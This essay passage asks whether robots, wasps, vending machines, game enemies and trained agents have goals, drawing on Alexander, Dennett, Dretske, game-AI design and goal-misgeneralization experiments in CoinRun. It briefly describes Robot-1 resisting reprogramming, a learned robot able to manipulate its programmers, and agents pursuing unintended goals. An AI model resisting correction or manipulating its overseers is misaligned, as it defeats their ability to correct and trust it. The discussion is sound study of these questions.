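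The fifth premise concerns attempts to keep the claim that the robot has a goal by defining the goal more narrowly. Alexander considers saying that the robot minimizes whatever its current visual system represents as blue, except for holograms, and calls this overfitting a curve. Suppose four successive readings are 1.1, 1.9, 3.2 and 3.8. A straight line misses each of them slightly and predicts about 5 for the next one. A cubic curve can go through all four exactly, but only by fitting their random variation, so its predictions for the next two readings, 2.5 and −1.9, are useless.

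The patched goal has the same problem. An agent that wanted its visual system to represent less blue could cover its camera, which the robot never does, so we would need another exception.

"Fire at whatever registers as blue" fits both the hologram and the lens without exception, so it doesn't overfit. But it is just the program with the word "goal" attached. The comments under Alexander's post show the problems with treating it as a real preference. One commenter suggested that the robot at most prefers shooting to not shooting when it sees blue. Another imagined the robot seeing itself in a blue-tinted mirror and shooting itself, after which it couldn't shoot anything. The reply was that a destroyed robot doesn't see blue either, so it is never left seeing blue and not shooting. But if the camera were indestructible and the gun weren't, the robot would destroy its own gun and still see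 blue that it couldn't shoot. Perhaps it prefers to *try* to shoot, but it would just as readily shoot the part of itself that holds its program, and then it wouldn't even try. At this point one of the commenters was inclined to agree that goals can't describe the robot's behaviour.

### The same tests on a game enemy

We can run similar tests on the five-line enemy that shoots whenever the player is visible. Its rule uses coordinates, not the sprite (the picture the game draws for a character).

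| Change | Someone who wants the player dead | The one-rule enemy |
|---|---|---|
| The game draws the player as a crate. | Walks past, unless the crate moves. | Shoots the player as usual. |
| The game draws a crate as the player. | Shoots, then notices that something is wrong. | Waits. |
| A programmer makes "player" in the rule refer to a crate. | Still goes after the player. | Shoots the crate and ignores the player. |
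| The player stands behind bulletproof glass, beside an open door. | Goes through the door. | Shoots the glass for as long as the player stays there. |

In the first two rows, the enemy does better than a person would because its rule uses the player's coordinates, which a disguise doesn't change. An enemy that used the picture on the screen, as the robot uses its camera, would not shoot the disguised player but would shoot the crate disguised as the player. Whether a trick works depends on which information the enemy's rule uses, so an enemy's success against a disguise is no better evidence that it has a goal than its failure would be.

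Changing what "player" refers to corresponds to the lens in the robot example, and the glass corresponds to the hologram. The enemy never uses the door, whether or not the designers made glass block its line of sight. If they did, it would stand and wait with the player in full view.

### Choosing an action for its consequences

One comment on Alexander's post points out that the robot's decisions do not depend on what effects they will have. We could test this by replacing the laser with a device that paints things blue. An agent that fired in order to reduce blue would stop when it learned what the device did, but the robot would go on painting. Likewise, the one-rule enemy would shoot exactly as before if its bullets healed the player.

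This condition separates the robot from a person better than a list of failures does, because a person who fires at a hologram by mistake is still trying to achieve a result. The same commenter later suggested using the condition to compare possible goals. For each possible outcome, we can ask how much of a decision could be explained by its effect on that outcome. The outcome that explains the most is the best candidate for the goal. He began to write up the idea but abandoned the draft as "just no good".

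Wei Dai, another commenter, described a second robot that poses a problem for the condition. It represents the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, and blue cells lower its utility. Before firing, it always predicts that shooting a blue cell will turn it some other colour. It therefore behaves exactly like Alexander's robot, and shoots at holograms too. Wei Dai asked what this robot "actually wants", given that the world isn't a grid of coloured cells.

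The two robots share a policy, so someone who takes the intentional stance and looks only at behaviour has to treat them alike, but their code differs. Wei Dai's robot chooses by the consequences it predicts, so it would stop firing if a programmer changed one line to make it predict that shooting turns cells blue. Alexander's robot contains no prediction to change. Wei Dai's robot would still fail the test with the paint, though, because its prediction stays the same whatever the device really does.

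One commenter thought that the robot wants whatever its current model says will leave the fewest blue cells, and that this rule probably matches no coherent set of preferences about the real world. The commenter who had proposed the condition thought that the robot might be pursuing a goal in the grid world but none in ours. On either view, this robot can have some kind of goal, but Alexander's robot can't. Anyone who accepts either view has to reject the idea that having a goal depends only on the policy.

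### Does a real goal have to defend itself?

Richard Kennaway, arguing from control theory, thought Alexander had moved too quickly from "this is the program" to "there is no goal". He compared this to arguing that a thing made of atoms can't have goals. On his view, a goal is the value at which a control system keeps some quantity. The robot keeps the number of blue objects at zero by firing whenever the number is above zero. It fails if its laser can't harm a blue object, just as a thermostat fails if a source of heat is too strong, but the robot is still a control system.

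Kennaway added that the robot's surroundings make it a control system, because shooting blue objects there destroys them. Alexander objected that no part of the program represents the number of blue objects.

Kennaway could have made a stronger case by saying that the robot controls the amount of blue in its camera image. Then the lens causes no failure, because the robot goes on removing whatever registers as blue. Only the hologram makes it fail. The one-rule enemy likewise has a better claim to the goal of having no player in view than to that of killing the player. On this reading, the observers were wrong about which goal the robot has, even if they were right that it has one.

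Alexander thought that having a goal takes more than control. He described another machine, Robot-1, which really has the goal of killing terrorists. If a hacker tried to reprogram it to make cars, Robot-1 would do everything it could to stop him, because the change would leave more terrorists alive. The blue-minimizing robot wouldn't use its laser on someone who was changing its program. Alexander took Robot-1's resistance to reprogramming as characteristic of a goal.

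Resistance to reprogramming is good evidence of a goal, but it is too strict a test for having any goal at all, so its absence shows little. To resist, Robot-1 has to know that it has a program, recognise what the hacker is doing and work out how it would behave afterwards. A mouse running from a cat can do none of this, yet it would be strange to conclude that the mouse isn't trying to escape. People who do understand such changes don't always resist them either. A smoker may go out at midnight, try three closed shops and borrow a cigarette from a stranger, yet gladly take a pill to get rid of the craving. The smoker wants a cigarette by any ordinary standard, and changes methods as readily as William James's Romeo.

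Alexander accepted that the robot has goals in Kennaway's sense and restated his claim more narrowly, arguing that these goals are neither reflective nor independent of context. This is easier to defend, but much less surprising, than his original claim that the robot isn't maximizing or minimizing anything.

### Urges and preferences in people

In a follow-up, Alexander applied the distinction to people. Someone on a diet may feel an urge to eat a cookie in front of them. But if the cookie were in a shop and a red button would send it straight to their stomach, they would feel no urge to press the button. They would press a green button that removed the urge without hesitation. Alexander concludes that the urge is a tendency, not a preference. A boy who wants to be an astronaut has a real preference to some degree, because he would press a button that made him one, avoid a button that took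 the wish away, and be angry later if a distraction made him miss the application.

Alexander thinks people are partly like the robot. Even their conscious preferences often fail to guide daily life, as when someone believes that helping others matters most but gives away much less than half of their income. He argues that we model other people as utility-maximizers because working out their behaviour from their brains would be hopeless. He models the computer opponent in the strategy game *Civilization IV* the same way. He hasn't seen its code, but he predicts it will attack an undefended border city, because taking cities helps a player win.

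This method is very close to Dennett's intentional stance, and Alexander and Dennett would probably predict the same moves. Alexander considers it a convenient simplification of something that really just executes behaviour, but Dennett would say that if it predicts well enough, there is no further fact that it leaves out.

The red button in Alexander's cookie example may show only that he ascribed the wrong goal, since someone who wants to taste a cookie has no reason to press a button that puts it in their stomach. The psychologist Bargh and a co-author hold in their "Selfish Goal" model that goals can work unconsciously and can lead a person to pursue them even against that person's wider interests. On this view, an unwelcome urge can be a goal. Whether the urge for a cookie is a goal would depend on what the person does when the usual way of getting a cookie fails, and Alexander's buttons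 don't test that very well.

### Training the robot and extending its goal

In *The blue-minimising robot and model splintering* (2021), AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong imagines a robot that learned to fire at blue objects because its trainers rewarded it for destroying them, instead of one whose rule was written by hand. This robot would seem to be a utility-maximizer designed, though not very well, to minimize blue. Armstrong asks whether it could improve its goal when it meets situations that its training did not cover.

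In Armstrong's story, a surgical robot notices that the blue things it destroys are mostly cancer cells, though some are healthy cells or free-floating dye. It also gets less reward if it fires too hard. It infers that its reward may be a rough stand-in for destroying cancer, so it cautiously avoids actions that would be bad under any of the likely goals and asks its programmers which one they meant. Later it learns that their answers are biased and that it could manipulate them, so it also considers what less biased programmers would want. By the end it is powerful enough to change society, but it still mostly limits itself to caring for cancer patients. Armstrong stresses that designers would have to build all this in. He thinks this might be possible because people manage it themselves, if imperfectly.

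His robot would probably cope with the hologram, but that doesn't refute Alexander, whose robot receives no reward and cannot revise anything. Armstrong's story also shows that the original rule, "if blue, fire", doesn't favour cancer over uniforms or paint. To choose between them, the improved robot has to use facts about its makers, such as that a surgical team built it. It seems more accurate to say that the robot acquires a goal from the people around it than that it discovers one it had all along.

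### The wasp at the burrow

Philosophers have long told a similar story about a real animal, the digger wasp *Sphex*. She brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow as food for her young, leaves it at the entrance and goes in, as if to check the burrow. Then she comes out and drags the cricket inside. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in to check again. The story goes that she once did this forty times. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such mindless routines, and Dennett used the example repeatedly over 30 years.

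Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the wasp anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published the experiment in 1879. Fabre did move one wasp's cricket forty times, but he also reported that wasps of the same species in another colony began dragging the cricket straight in, some of them after two or three attempts. George and Elizabeth Peckham repeated the experiment on an American wasp on three days, and she skipped the check after four, four and seven repetitions. The popular version comes from a 1963 book by the engineer Dean Wooldridge. One of his listed references described the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph as Fabre's, but Wooldridge left it out.

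Later biologists also got mixed results. In the largest test Keijzer describes, from 1985, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps to as many as 15 positions. Twelve wasps repeated the check all 15 times, ten broke out of the routine, five gave up looking for the prey, and four didn't finish for other reasons. Brockmann thought the repetition was probably useful, because prey can easily get stuck in the burrow. Walter Teschner found in 1959 that some wasps of a related group need the trip inside to turn round. He also watched a wasp on a steep slope fail six times to catch hold of her caterpillar in time. On her seventh try, she gripped it by the middle, held it above the hole and braked it with her legs while she turned.

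The rigid version is still taught. NC State's *Case Study*, a page on sand wasps, presents Fabre's experiment as a clear illustration of innate behaviour. Keijzer suggests that the story is popular partly because people stop seeing an animal as an agent once an experimenter seems to have complete control over it. He cites a study in which moving shapes that usually looked alive stopped looking alive when viewers controlled the display. This is only a hypothesis, but it may also explain some of the appeal of Alexander's story, in which the reader arranges the projector and fits the lens. But Alexander invented his robot, so he can stipulate that it will never do anything else, which nobody can do for a real wasp.

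The forty repetitions alone make wasps seem much less flexible than they are. Even Fabre's most stubborn wasp found the cricket each time he moved it and brought it back to the entrance, so she corrected for part of the disturbance while repeating another part of her routine. Biologists found that wasps of a related species inspect several nests and adjust how many caterpillars they bring to each according to how much food is left and how far the larva has grown.

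### No goal, or a narrow one?

A single failure in strange conditions doesn't prove that an agent has no goal, since every agent fails in some conditions. Soldiers shoot at decoys, and a person who has never heard of holograms might well fire at one. Alexander also has to show that no other goal remains once the obvious one is ruled out, and for that he needs his argument about overfitting as well as the hologram.

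The hologram and the lens show that the robot isn't minimizing the amount of blue in the world, but they leave open a narrower goal, such as keeping blue out of its camera image. Similarly, the glass and the open door count against saying that the one-rule enemy wants the player dead, but they don't rule out the goal of having no player in view. Bennett would reject the narrower goals too, because the robot and the enemy each have one kind of input and one kind of response. He could do so just by reading the rule, without any of these tricks.

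We can often tell a narrow goal from a wider goal pursued badly by what the system does after it fails. Someone who wants the player dead but doesn't understand glass will shoot a few times and then try something else, perhaps something equally useless. Teschner's wasp likewise changed her grip. The one-rule enemy responds only to the latest frame, so it keeps shooting at the glass in the same way however many times it has failed. The robot has no memory of its earlier visits to the projector either. Neither one's behavior after failing suggests that it was trying to achieve more than its rule specifies.

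A designer could easily give the enemy a memory by adding a rule that after 20 shots without a hit it walks to the nearest door. It would then get past the glass, and an observer would have a little more reason to say it wants the player dead. But if the player then locks the door and the enemy just stands pushing at it, the new rule has only moved the failure from the glass to the door.

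## The vending machine and whether a program's goals belong to its designers

A designer who gives an enemy a rule about doors has a purpose in doing so, whether or not the enemy has one. Alexander held that makers lose their goal when they turn it into code. The opposite view is that the makers' goal is the only one a program has, and Dennett came close to this early in his career. Pinchbeck quotes a 1969 passage in which Dennett wrote that any intentionality a computer has comes from the people who created it. If that is right, any goal a zombieman has comes from somebody at id Software.

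In the same passage, Dennett wrote that a computer pursues goals only relative to people's interpretation of its motions. Those people need not be its creators. By 1971, when he called the chess computer an intentional system, he was relying on interpretation, since an opponent can predict the machine's moves without knowing who programmed it or why.

### A coin machine in Panama

In 1987 Dennett published an example of a machine whose makers and users want different things from it. Dennett and Haugeland include it in their article on intentionality. A soft-drink machine from the United States contains a device that accepts quarters (25-cent coins). When a quarter drops in, the device enters a state Dennett calls Q, which loosely means "here is a US quarter". The device sometimes also enters Q when it receives a slug, a worthless metal disc, and sometimes rejects a genuine quarter.

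The vending machine responds to discs with certain physical properties, and a well-made slug has those properties. Nothing inside the machine makes accepting a slug a mistake. It counts as one only because the people who design, build, own and use the machine want it to accept quarters.

Now suppose that someone installs the machine in Panama. American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas from the same stock as US quarters, and standard vending machines can't distinguish those minted between 1966 and 1984 from quarters. The coins differ only in their stamped designs, which the machine doesn't check, so it goes into the same physical state for the same discs as before. But that state now means "here is a quarter-balboa", and a US quarter is now a kind of slug.

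Dennett, following the philosopher Ruth Millikan, says that when the meaning changes depends on why the machine is there. If the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it because it could detect quarter-balboas, it correctly detects the first one it accepts, even if a counter inside still shows ten years of American sales. If the machine arrived by mistake, its first acceptance of a quarter-balboa means nothing. Later acceptances begin to mean something once somebody notices that the machine is useful and puts it to work. An engineer could not tell which had happened by taking the machine apart.

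### Original and derived intentionality

Dennett and his opponents agree that the coin device has at most derived intentionality, meaning that its states are about something only because of the people who make and use it. Dennett and Haugeland give the example of a printed sentence about Napoleon's exile to Elba. The ink is about Napoleon because people with beliefs about him use such marks to communicate. In the Philosophy Now interview *Minds and Machines*, Dennett mentions a map of Dublin, which is about the city's streets in the same derived way. Many people feel that a thought about Dublin, by contrast, seems to be about Dublin without anyone having assigned it that meaning. Philosophers call this original or intrinsic intentionality.

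A derived goal is more than an as-if goal. Searle's dry lawn isn't thirsty, whereas a map really does show the way to the river, though only because people draw and read maps.

The encyclopedia article, drawing on Haugeland's discussion, extends the idea to computers. A printed encyclopedia is a tool that contains information only for its readers. A computer that uses the same text to answer typed questions is still a tool, with only the derived goal of answering correctly, though naive users may think they are talking to somebody. Winning is also a derived goal for a chess computer. It seems more independent because it works against its user and may set traps, but people built it to do so.

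Dennett remarks that this is a persuasive theme and not really an argument. It applies one intuition to cleverer and cleverer machines but gives no reason why no amount of cleverness could make a difference. If we accept the intuition anyway, "it wants to kill me" could be true of a zombieman in the way that "it wants to win" is true of the chess computer, provided its makers built it to kill the player.

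### Dennett's reply

When Dennett presented the vending machine example to Jerry Fodor, Fodor immediately replied that it was irrelevant, because Searle was right that artefacts have only derived intentionality. Dennett agreed that this was true of vending machines, but he disagreed with Fodor about people.

Suppose we take Jones, who is used to seeing horses, to a planet that has schmorses instead, a different species that only trained biologists with special equipment can tell from horses. When Jones sees one, does he wrongly believe that it is a horse, or rightly believe that it is a schmorse? Fodor, Searle and Fred Dretske, another American philosopher, think there must be a fact about what Jones believes, however hard it is to discover. Dennett applies the same rules to Jones as to the vending machine in Panama. He thinks the meaning of Jones's state depends on its function, and if its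 function leaves the question open, nothing else settles it.

To support this, he imagines someone who wants to be alive in the year 2401 and can only do so by hibernating in a capsule. Nobody can be relied on to look after the capsule for four centuries, so the sleeper builds a robot to carry it. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger, and compete or form alliances with robots that carry other sleepers. It will need plans that its builder never thought of, and another robot might even persuade it to abandon its mission. Anyone who thinks that artefacts can have only derived goals must say that this robot's goals are derived too.

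But the biologist Richard Dawkins describes living things, including people, as survival machines that natural selection has designed to preserve their genes. If the robot's goals are derived because something designed it to keep a sleeper alive, then ours are derived too. Dennett concludes that a shopping list someone remembers has no more original meaning than one on a piece of paper.

This changes how the sentence from 1969 reads. Alone, it seems to contrast computers with their creators, who have original intentionality. In 1987 Dennett rejected any such contrast and wrote that he had never believed in original intentionality. Whatever he had thought about people in 1969, he no longer treated "derived" as a reason to take a machine's goals less seriously than a person's.

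Dennett himself points out a weakness in the comparison between the robot and people. The sleeper had a purpose in mind when building the robot, but natural selection has no mind and represents nothing. A map gets its meaning from people who mean something by it. If natural selection means nothing, human goals can't be derived from it in the same way. They could be derived only in the weaker sense that it produced them.

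Dennett replies that natural selection still favours one design over another for a reason. Hearts survived because they pump blood, not because they beat rhythmically, so pumping blood is what hearts are for, although nobody had that purpose in mind. More than twenty years later, Dennett returned to the idea in *Darwin's “strange inversion of reasoning”*, building on a Victorian critic's complaint that, in Darwin's theory, something can make a perfect machine without knowing how. The critic thought this was absurd, but Dennett regards it as the discovery that connects physics with purpose. This explains well how things without a designer can have functions, but it leaves open what turns a function into a goal, since a heart doesn't want to pump blood.

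*Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) finds four claims in one of Dennett's papers on the subject: that humans lack original intentionality, that they have only derived intentionality, that there is no distinction between the two, and that original intentionality does not exist. It argues that he fails to establish any of them for the contents of thoughts. Some of the claims also conflict, since people can't have only the derived kind if the two kinds aren't distinct. Dennett was also willing to call natural selection's intentionality original, if anything deserved the name, which is hard to reconcile with saying that nothing has it.

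Dennett's comparison does support a more modest conclusion, that a goal can belong to something other than its source and differ in content from any goal we might attribute to the source. He notes that our interests can diverge from those of our genes. A couple who use contraception want sex without a child. Natural selection gave them the desire for sex, but we don't therefore say that they really want more copies of their genes. Similarly, the fact that somebody built an enemy for a purpose doesn't show that any goal it has must be the builder's. It doesn't show that the enemy has a goal either, since somebody built the coin device for a purpose too.

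### Dretske on wiring and learning

Dretske had a more specific reason for crediting the designer. A short circuit can make a doorbell ring when nobody has pressed the button. That ring is misleading only because people gave the bell the job of indicating that somebody is at the door. To work out when a state's meaning belongs to the system itself, Dretske looked for cases in which the meaning helps explain what the system does.

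In the soft-drink machine, Q releases a can because an engineer who knew that Q normally occurs when a quarter drops in connected Q to the release. What Q indicates matters to this explanation only because the engineer knew about it. In contrast, if a rat gets food only when it presses a lever while a light is on, then after enough trials, whatever state in its brain indicates the light will make it press. This connection forms because the state occurs when the light is on, which is when pressing brings food. So what the state indicates explains why it now controls the rat's behaviour, without any engineer having to know about it.

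By this standard, the five-line enemy has no goal of its own. It shoots when it sees the player because a programmer wrote a line connecting the two. The same goes for the zombieman and the Grunts, however long their code is. But Dretske granted that we could in principle create an artefact that acquired original intentionality by learning, though not one that had it from the moment of its creation.

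Fodor objected that Dretske needs a sharp line between a period of learning, in which a state is still acquiring its meaning, and a later period in which it can be mistaken, and that any such line would be arbitrary. Dennett objected that natural selection is also a process of trial and error. A newly hatched cuckoo tries to roll the other eggs out of the nest. It hasn't learned to do this, but the behaviour spread among its ancestors because it removed competitors for food. If an animal's own history of success can give its states meaning, Dennett saw no reason why its ancestors' history couldn't. Dretske accepted that, on his view, there are no innate beliefs.

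That answer would be awkward for games with trained characters. Suppose a studio trains a character for a month and then ships a million copies of the finished program. The copies have learned nothing themselves and behave as they do because someone copied a file. Dretske would apparently have to say that the original has goals and the copies don't, although the programs are identical. He could answer that the copies inherit their meaning from the original, but then it's hard to see why a cuckoo can't inherit meaning from its ancestors.

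Dretske still helps us separate the engineer's contribution from the machine's. If a person chose every connection in a program for what it would achieve, any intelligence in those choices was the person's. The implications for a game enemy depend on what the person was trying to achieve.

### Enemies that are supposed to lose

Game designers rarely want enemies to kill the player. *Artificial Intelligence and Computer Games*, a set of University of Michigan lecture slides by Laird and Jamin, lists eleven pieces of advice from the game developer Lars Lidén under the heading "artificial stupidity". Lidén advises that an enemy should miss with its first shot, because unexpected damage feels unfair. When it first sees the player, it should do something other than shoot, such as run for cover. It should also aim badly, so that the air is full of bullets and the player keeps moving. The shooter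 *Half-Life* spread some characters' shots by as much as 40 degrees.

An enemy that followed part of this advice might run the following rules:

```
if the player has just come into view:
    shout and run for cover
otherwise, if two other enemies are already attacking:
    reload or change position
otherwise, if the player is nearly dead:
    back off and become easier to kill
otherwise, if this is the first shot:
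    miss
otherwise:
    shoot, with poor aim
```

Lidén recommends that enemies back off when one more hit would kill the player, so that the player feels a sense of achievement after a narrow escape. Someone who wanted to kill the player might run for cover or wait for a clear shot, but they wouldn't back off at that point. Laird and Jamin say that the player is supposed to win, and they describe machine opponents as babysitters. So if we attribute the makers' goal to the enemy, that goal is something like "give the player an exciting fight and then lose" rather than "kill the player".

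A defender of the designer view can reply that makers often give a thing a job that differs from their own final aim. A mousetrap's job is to kill mice, even if its owner's aim is a clean kitchen. In the same way, the enemy's job may be to kill the player, even if the studio's aim is to entertain. But the mousetrap's owner would welcome a trap that killed more mice. A studio could easily make its enemies deadlier by removing the deliberate misses, but studios are advised not to. The enemy's job is closer to a sparring partner's, which is to look dangerous without knocking the boxer out.

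The same test gives a different answer for a chess program whose makers want it to be as strong as possible. They would welcome any change that helped it win more games, so its derived goal is to win. A player who faced the chess program and then the enemy might say that both want to beat him, but only the chess program got that goal from its makers.

Knowing the designer's goal can help a player predict a game. Laird and Jamin describe racing games that slow the leading cars and speed up those behind to keep the race close. A player who thinks the other drivers want to win will expect a leading car to pull away. One who realises the designers wanted a close finish can dawdle until the last stretch and then overtake. The second player makes the better prediction by taking the intentional stance towards the designers, and doesn't need to attribute any goal to the cars.

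### A bug, a team and a borrowed script

Suppose a programmer accidentally reverses the five-line enemy's visibility test. The enemy now shoots at the wall while the player is behind it and stops when the player steps out. The computer is running the code exactly as written. Saul Kripke, another American philosopher, observed that whether a machine is malfunctioning depends on what its designer intended, and the designer view explains why this is a bug. But a player who relied on the designer's intention would stay behind the wall, even though it is safer to stand in full view.

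Studios sometimes make use of mistakes in their games. In one of Lidén's examples, a character throws a grenade that bounces back and blows the character up. This looks stupid, so Lidén suggests having the character look frightened and shout "Doh!" before the explosion. Suppose instead that a studio decides at a meeting to keep the bounce as it is because testers laughed at it. By the rule Dennett applied in Panama, the bounce then acquires a purpose, although the code has not changed. That seems acceptable as a claim about what the bounce is for, but it would be much stranger to say that the meeting made the character want something.

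The coin device has a clear function because its designers, builders, owners and users agree about what it should do. The people who make a game enemy may disagree. A writer may want a hateful demon, a programmer may want to show off its clever movement, and a manager may want it to be easier to kill. In *Doom*, the movement code brings monsters towards the player, but a level designer can draw an invisible line that holds them back. A monster that stops at the line does what the level designer wanted, but not what the movement code was written to do. We could say that the monster has two conflicting derived goals, or look for an aim the whole team shares. They presumably all want the game to be good, but nobody would call that the monster's goal.

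Users' purposes matter too, as the franchise-holder in Panama shows. The user of a game enemy is the player, who uses a zombieman as a weapon when he lures it into shooting an imp. If a user's purpose were enough to give a program a goal, the zombieman would then have the goal of helping the player, even though it will attack him again a moment later.

Reused scripts are the closest parallel in games to the vending machine's move to Panama. Pinchbeck notes that the shooter *S.T.A.L.K.E.R.* (2007) divides its human characters into six factions, including the Army, Bandits and Freedom, although they are all essentially the same agent. Here the designers have at least changed something in the program, which has to record each character's faction. In *Deus Ex* (2000), the soldiers of one faction want to kill those of another because they believe their enemies support a regime responsible for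 spreading a lethal virus. That belief comes from the story, so if the writers replaced the virus with a quarrel about taxes and left the code alone, the soldiers would fight exactly as before.

Finally, suppose a programmer pastes a guard's script onto a deer by mistake, and the deer charges at the player. Another studio deliberately gives its deer the same script to surprise people. On the rule from Panama, only the second deer's charge has a purpose, although the player has the same reason to run from both.

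Dennett eventually put little weight on what makers say about their products. He wrote that someone may set out to make a pocket watch and produce a useless watch that is a superb paperweight. He thought we can attribute functions more reliably by looking at what a thing does well than by studying its design history. For game enemies, we can learn from the makers' intentions what counts as a fault and often why a rule is there. But we have to examine an enemy's behaviour and code to find out what it will do, including whether it will do anything that deserves to be called pursuing a goal.

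### The agent that ran past the coin

The designer view faces a different difficulty when nobody has written the character's rules. In reinforcement learning, a program acts by trial and error, and a training procedure adjusts it to earn more of a reward that researchers define. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes agents trained this way on *CoinRun*, a simple platform game. The character starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. Each agent was a neural network that received only the screen image. The game generated new levels automatically, so an agent couldn't succeed by memorising a few of them.

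In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agent still skillfully avoided the dangers, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. They called this goal misgeneralization, because the agent kept its abilities in the new levels while appearing to pursue a goal other than the one they had rewarded.

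An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident, so the researchers worked out how often it would miss the coin if the coin were invisible. Their agent missed less often, which suggests the coin had at least some influence on it. When they placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more reliably.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with the same result. It also found that an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect coins wherever they were. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a standard agent, trained on 100,000 levels, that got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for the baseline agent. The difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck. The same work describes another agent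 that kept learning in the test levels without any information about reward, and that turned back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck.

"Run to the end" fits the designer view poorly, because nobody gave the agent that purpose. The researchers didn't write a rule for running right, and the reward they chose was for something else. A defender might point out that the behaviour still came from their choices, since they chose the reward and put the coin on the right. They also set up the experiment to look for this kind of failure, so in one sense the agent did what they hoped, though not what they had specified. Langosco and colleagues compare this mismatch to evolution, which selects for having descendants and has produced people who tend to care more about food or love.

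Dretske's argument for crediting the engineer doesn't apply here either. The agent runs right in response to what it sees because running right brought reward in training, much as the rat learned to press the lever in response to the light. If learning gives a system goals of its own, this agent is a much better candidate than a zombieman.

Which goal the agent would have is less clear. Training kept the habit of running right because it led to the coin, as natural selection kept hearts because they pump blood. One could therefore say that the running is *for* getting coins, and that the agent makes a mistake when it runs past one. Dennett discusses a frog that snaps at a lead pellet. We can say that its eye wrongly signaled a fly or correctly signaled a small dark moving thing, depending on whether we go by what the signal is for or what triggers it.

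Experiments can at least show which description predicts behaviour better. In another test, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. "Go to the line" and "go to the yellow thing" had fitted its behaviour in training equally well. It now went for the gem 89% of the time, excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to get there. Nobody could have predicted this from the designers' intention, because they had rewarded an object that was both yellow and a line.

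Looking inside the *CoinRun* agent made the question harder, because its reward, its estimates of reward and its moves didn't all point to the same goal. The agent was rewarded for getting the coin. It had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated how much reward was still to come. In 950 images from different stages of levels, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The researchers then let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate was typically highest just before the wall, but the actor kept going right, through the wall, all 114 times it got there.

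The *CoinRun* results don't rule out that "go right and jump over things" is only another stimulus-response rule, written by training instead of a programmer, since the way to the end of a level is mostly to the right. A further experiment makes this less plausible. The researchers trained an agent on mazes that always had a piece of cheese in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. The route to a corner often leads away from it for a while, so an agent that only pushed up and to the right would get stuck in a dead end, like the zombieman in the alcove. This agent could take a different route in each new maze and still reach the same corner, even though the cheese was no longer there and no designer had made the corner its goal.

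## The soldiers of F.E.A.R. and goals written into the code

Monolith Productions' programmers wrote down what the enemies in the 2005 shooter *F.E.A.R.* should achieve, whereas nobody told the maze agent to go to the corner. They wrote these as separate items with names such as Patrol and KillEnemy, and each enemy's code works out how to achieve them. *Three States and a Plan* (Orkin, 2006), a paper for a conference of game developers, explains the method. If any scripted enemy has the goal of killing the player, one of the enemies in *F.E.A.R.* should.

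### How a soldier makes a plan

Like a Doom monster, a F.E.A.R. soldier is a state machine, but it has only three states: Goto, Animate and UseSmartObject, which is a variant of Animate. Orkin points out that all any game character does is move around and play animations. A soldier who takes cover goes to a spot and plays a ducking animation, and one who attacks repeats a firing animation. The hard part is choosing where to go and what to play. In most games, a programmer specifies these choices for every situation, but Monolith left them to a planner, a program that takes a target state and a list of actions and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the target.

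The planner represents the world as a short list of variables, such as TargetDead and WeaponLoaded. A goal specifies the values that some of these variables should have. Each action has a cost, preconditions that must hold before a soldier can perform it, and effects, which are the values it is supposed to produce. The planner works on the goal with the highest priority, and if it can't find a plan, the soldier falls back on a lower-priority goal.

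Suppose a soldier with an empty gun sees the player in the distance. Its goal is KillEnemy, which requires TargetDead to be true. The preconditions and effects below follow Orkin's description, but the costs are invented for the example.

| Action | Precondition | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | The weapon is loaded. | The target is dead. | 2 |
| Reload | None | The weapon is loaded. | 1 |
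| AttackMelee (a punch or kick) | The target is close. | The target is dead. | 1 |
| Goto (run up to the target) | None | The target is close. | 4 |

To find the cheapest plan, F.E.A.R. uses A*, a search method that games normally use to find the shortest route across a map. For each unfinished plan, A* adds the cost so far to an estimate of the cost still to come, then extends the plan with the lowest total. A simple estimate here is the number of conditions that the plan has yet to meet, since each will cost at least 1. One can work backwards from the goal:

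1. Two actions can make the target dead. AttackMelee costs 1 and leaves one condition to meet, so its total is 1 + 1 = 2. Attack costs 2 and also leaves one condition, so its total is 2 + 1 = 3.
2. AttackMelee has the lower total, so the planner extends it first. Getting close takes Goto, which brings the cost to 1 + 4 = 5.
3. Attack now has the lower total. Loading the weapon takes Reload, which brings the cost to 2 + 1 = 3, and no conditions remain.
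4. Nothing else can cost less than 3, so the plan is to reload and then attack.

If we delete Reload from the soldier's list, the planner can't use Attack, because no other action loads the weapon. It returns the plan that costs 5 instead, and the soldier runs up and hits the player, although nobody wrote a rule for soldiers who can't reload. If we also delete AttackMelee, no plan achieves KillEnemy, and a soldier whose only other goal is Patrol will go back to patrolling.

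Soldiers also replan during the game. In Orkin's example, a soldier comes through a door, sees the player and opens fire. If the player holds the door shut, the soldier tries to open it, fails, and kicks it. When that fails too, it dives through a window and ends up close enough to hit the player. After each failure, it can record the obstacle in a memory that the planner uses for the next search. The soldier keeps the same end and changes the means, so it does much better on William James's test than the one-rule enemy, which just kept shooting at the bulletproof glass.

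The soldier chooses actions for the effects that a programmer has listed, but these may not be the real effects. If someone deleted "the target is dead" from the effects of Attack, the soldier would stop using its gun for KillEnemy, even if the bullets were just as deadly. If someone left the list alone but made the bullets heal the player, nothing in Orkin's description suggests that the soldier would stop shooting. Wei Dai's version of the blue-minimizing robot had the same weakness. Still, the soldier's choice depends on a predicted outcome, unlike a Doom monster's.

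### The soldier, the assassin and the rat

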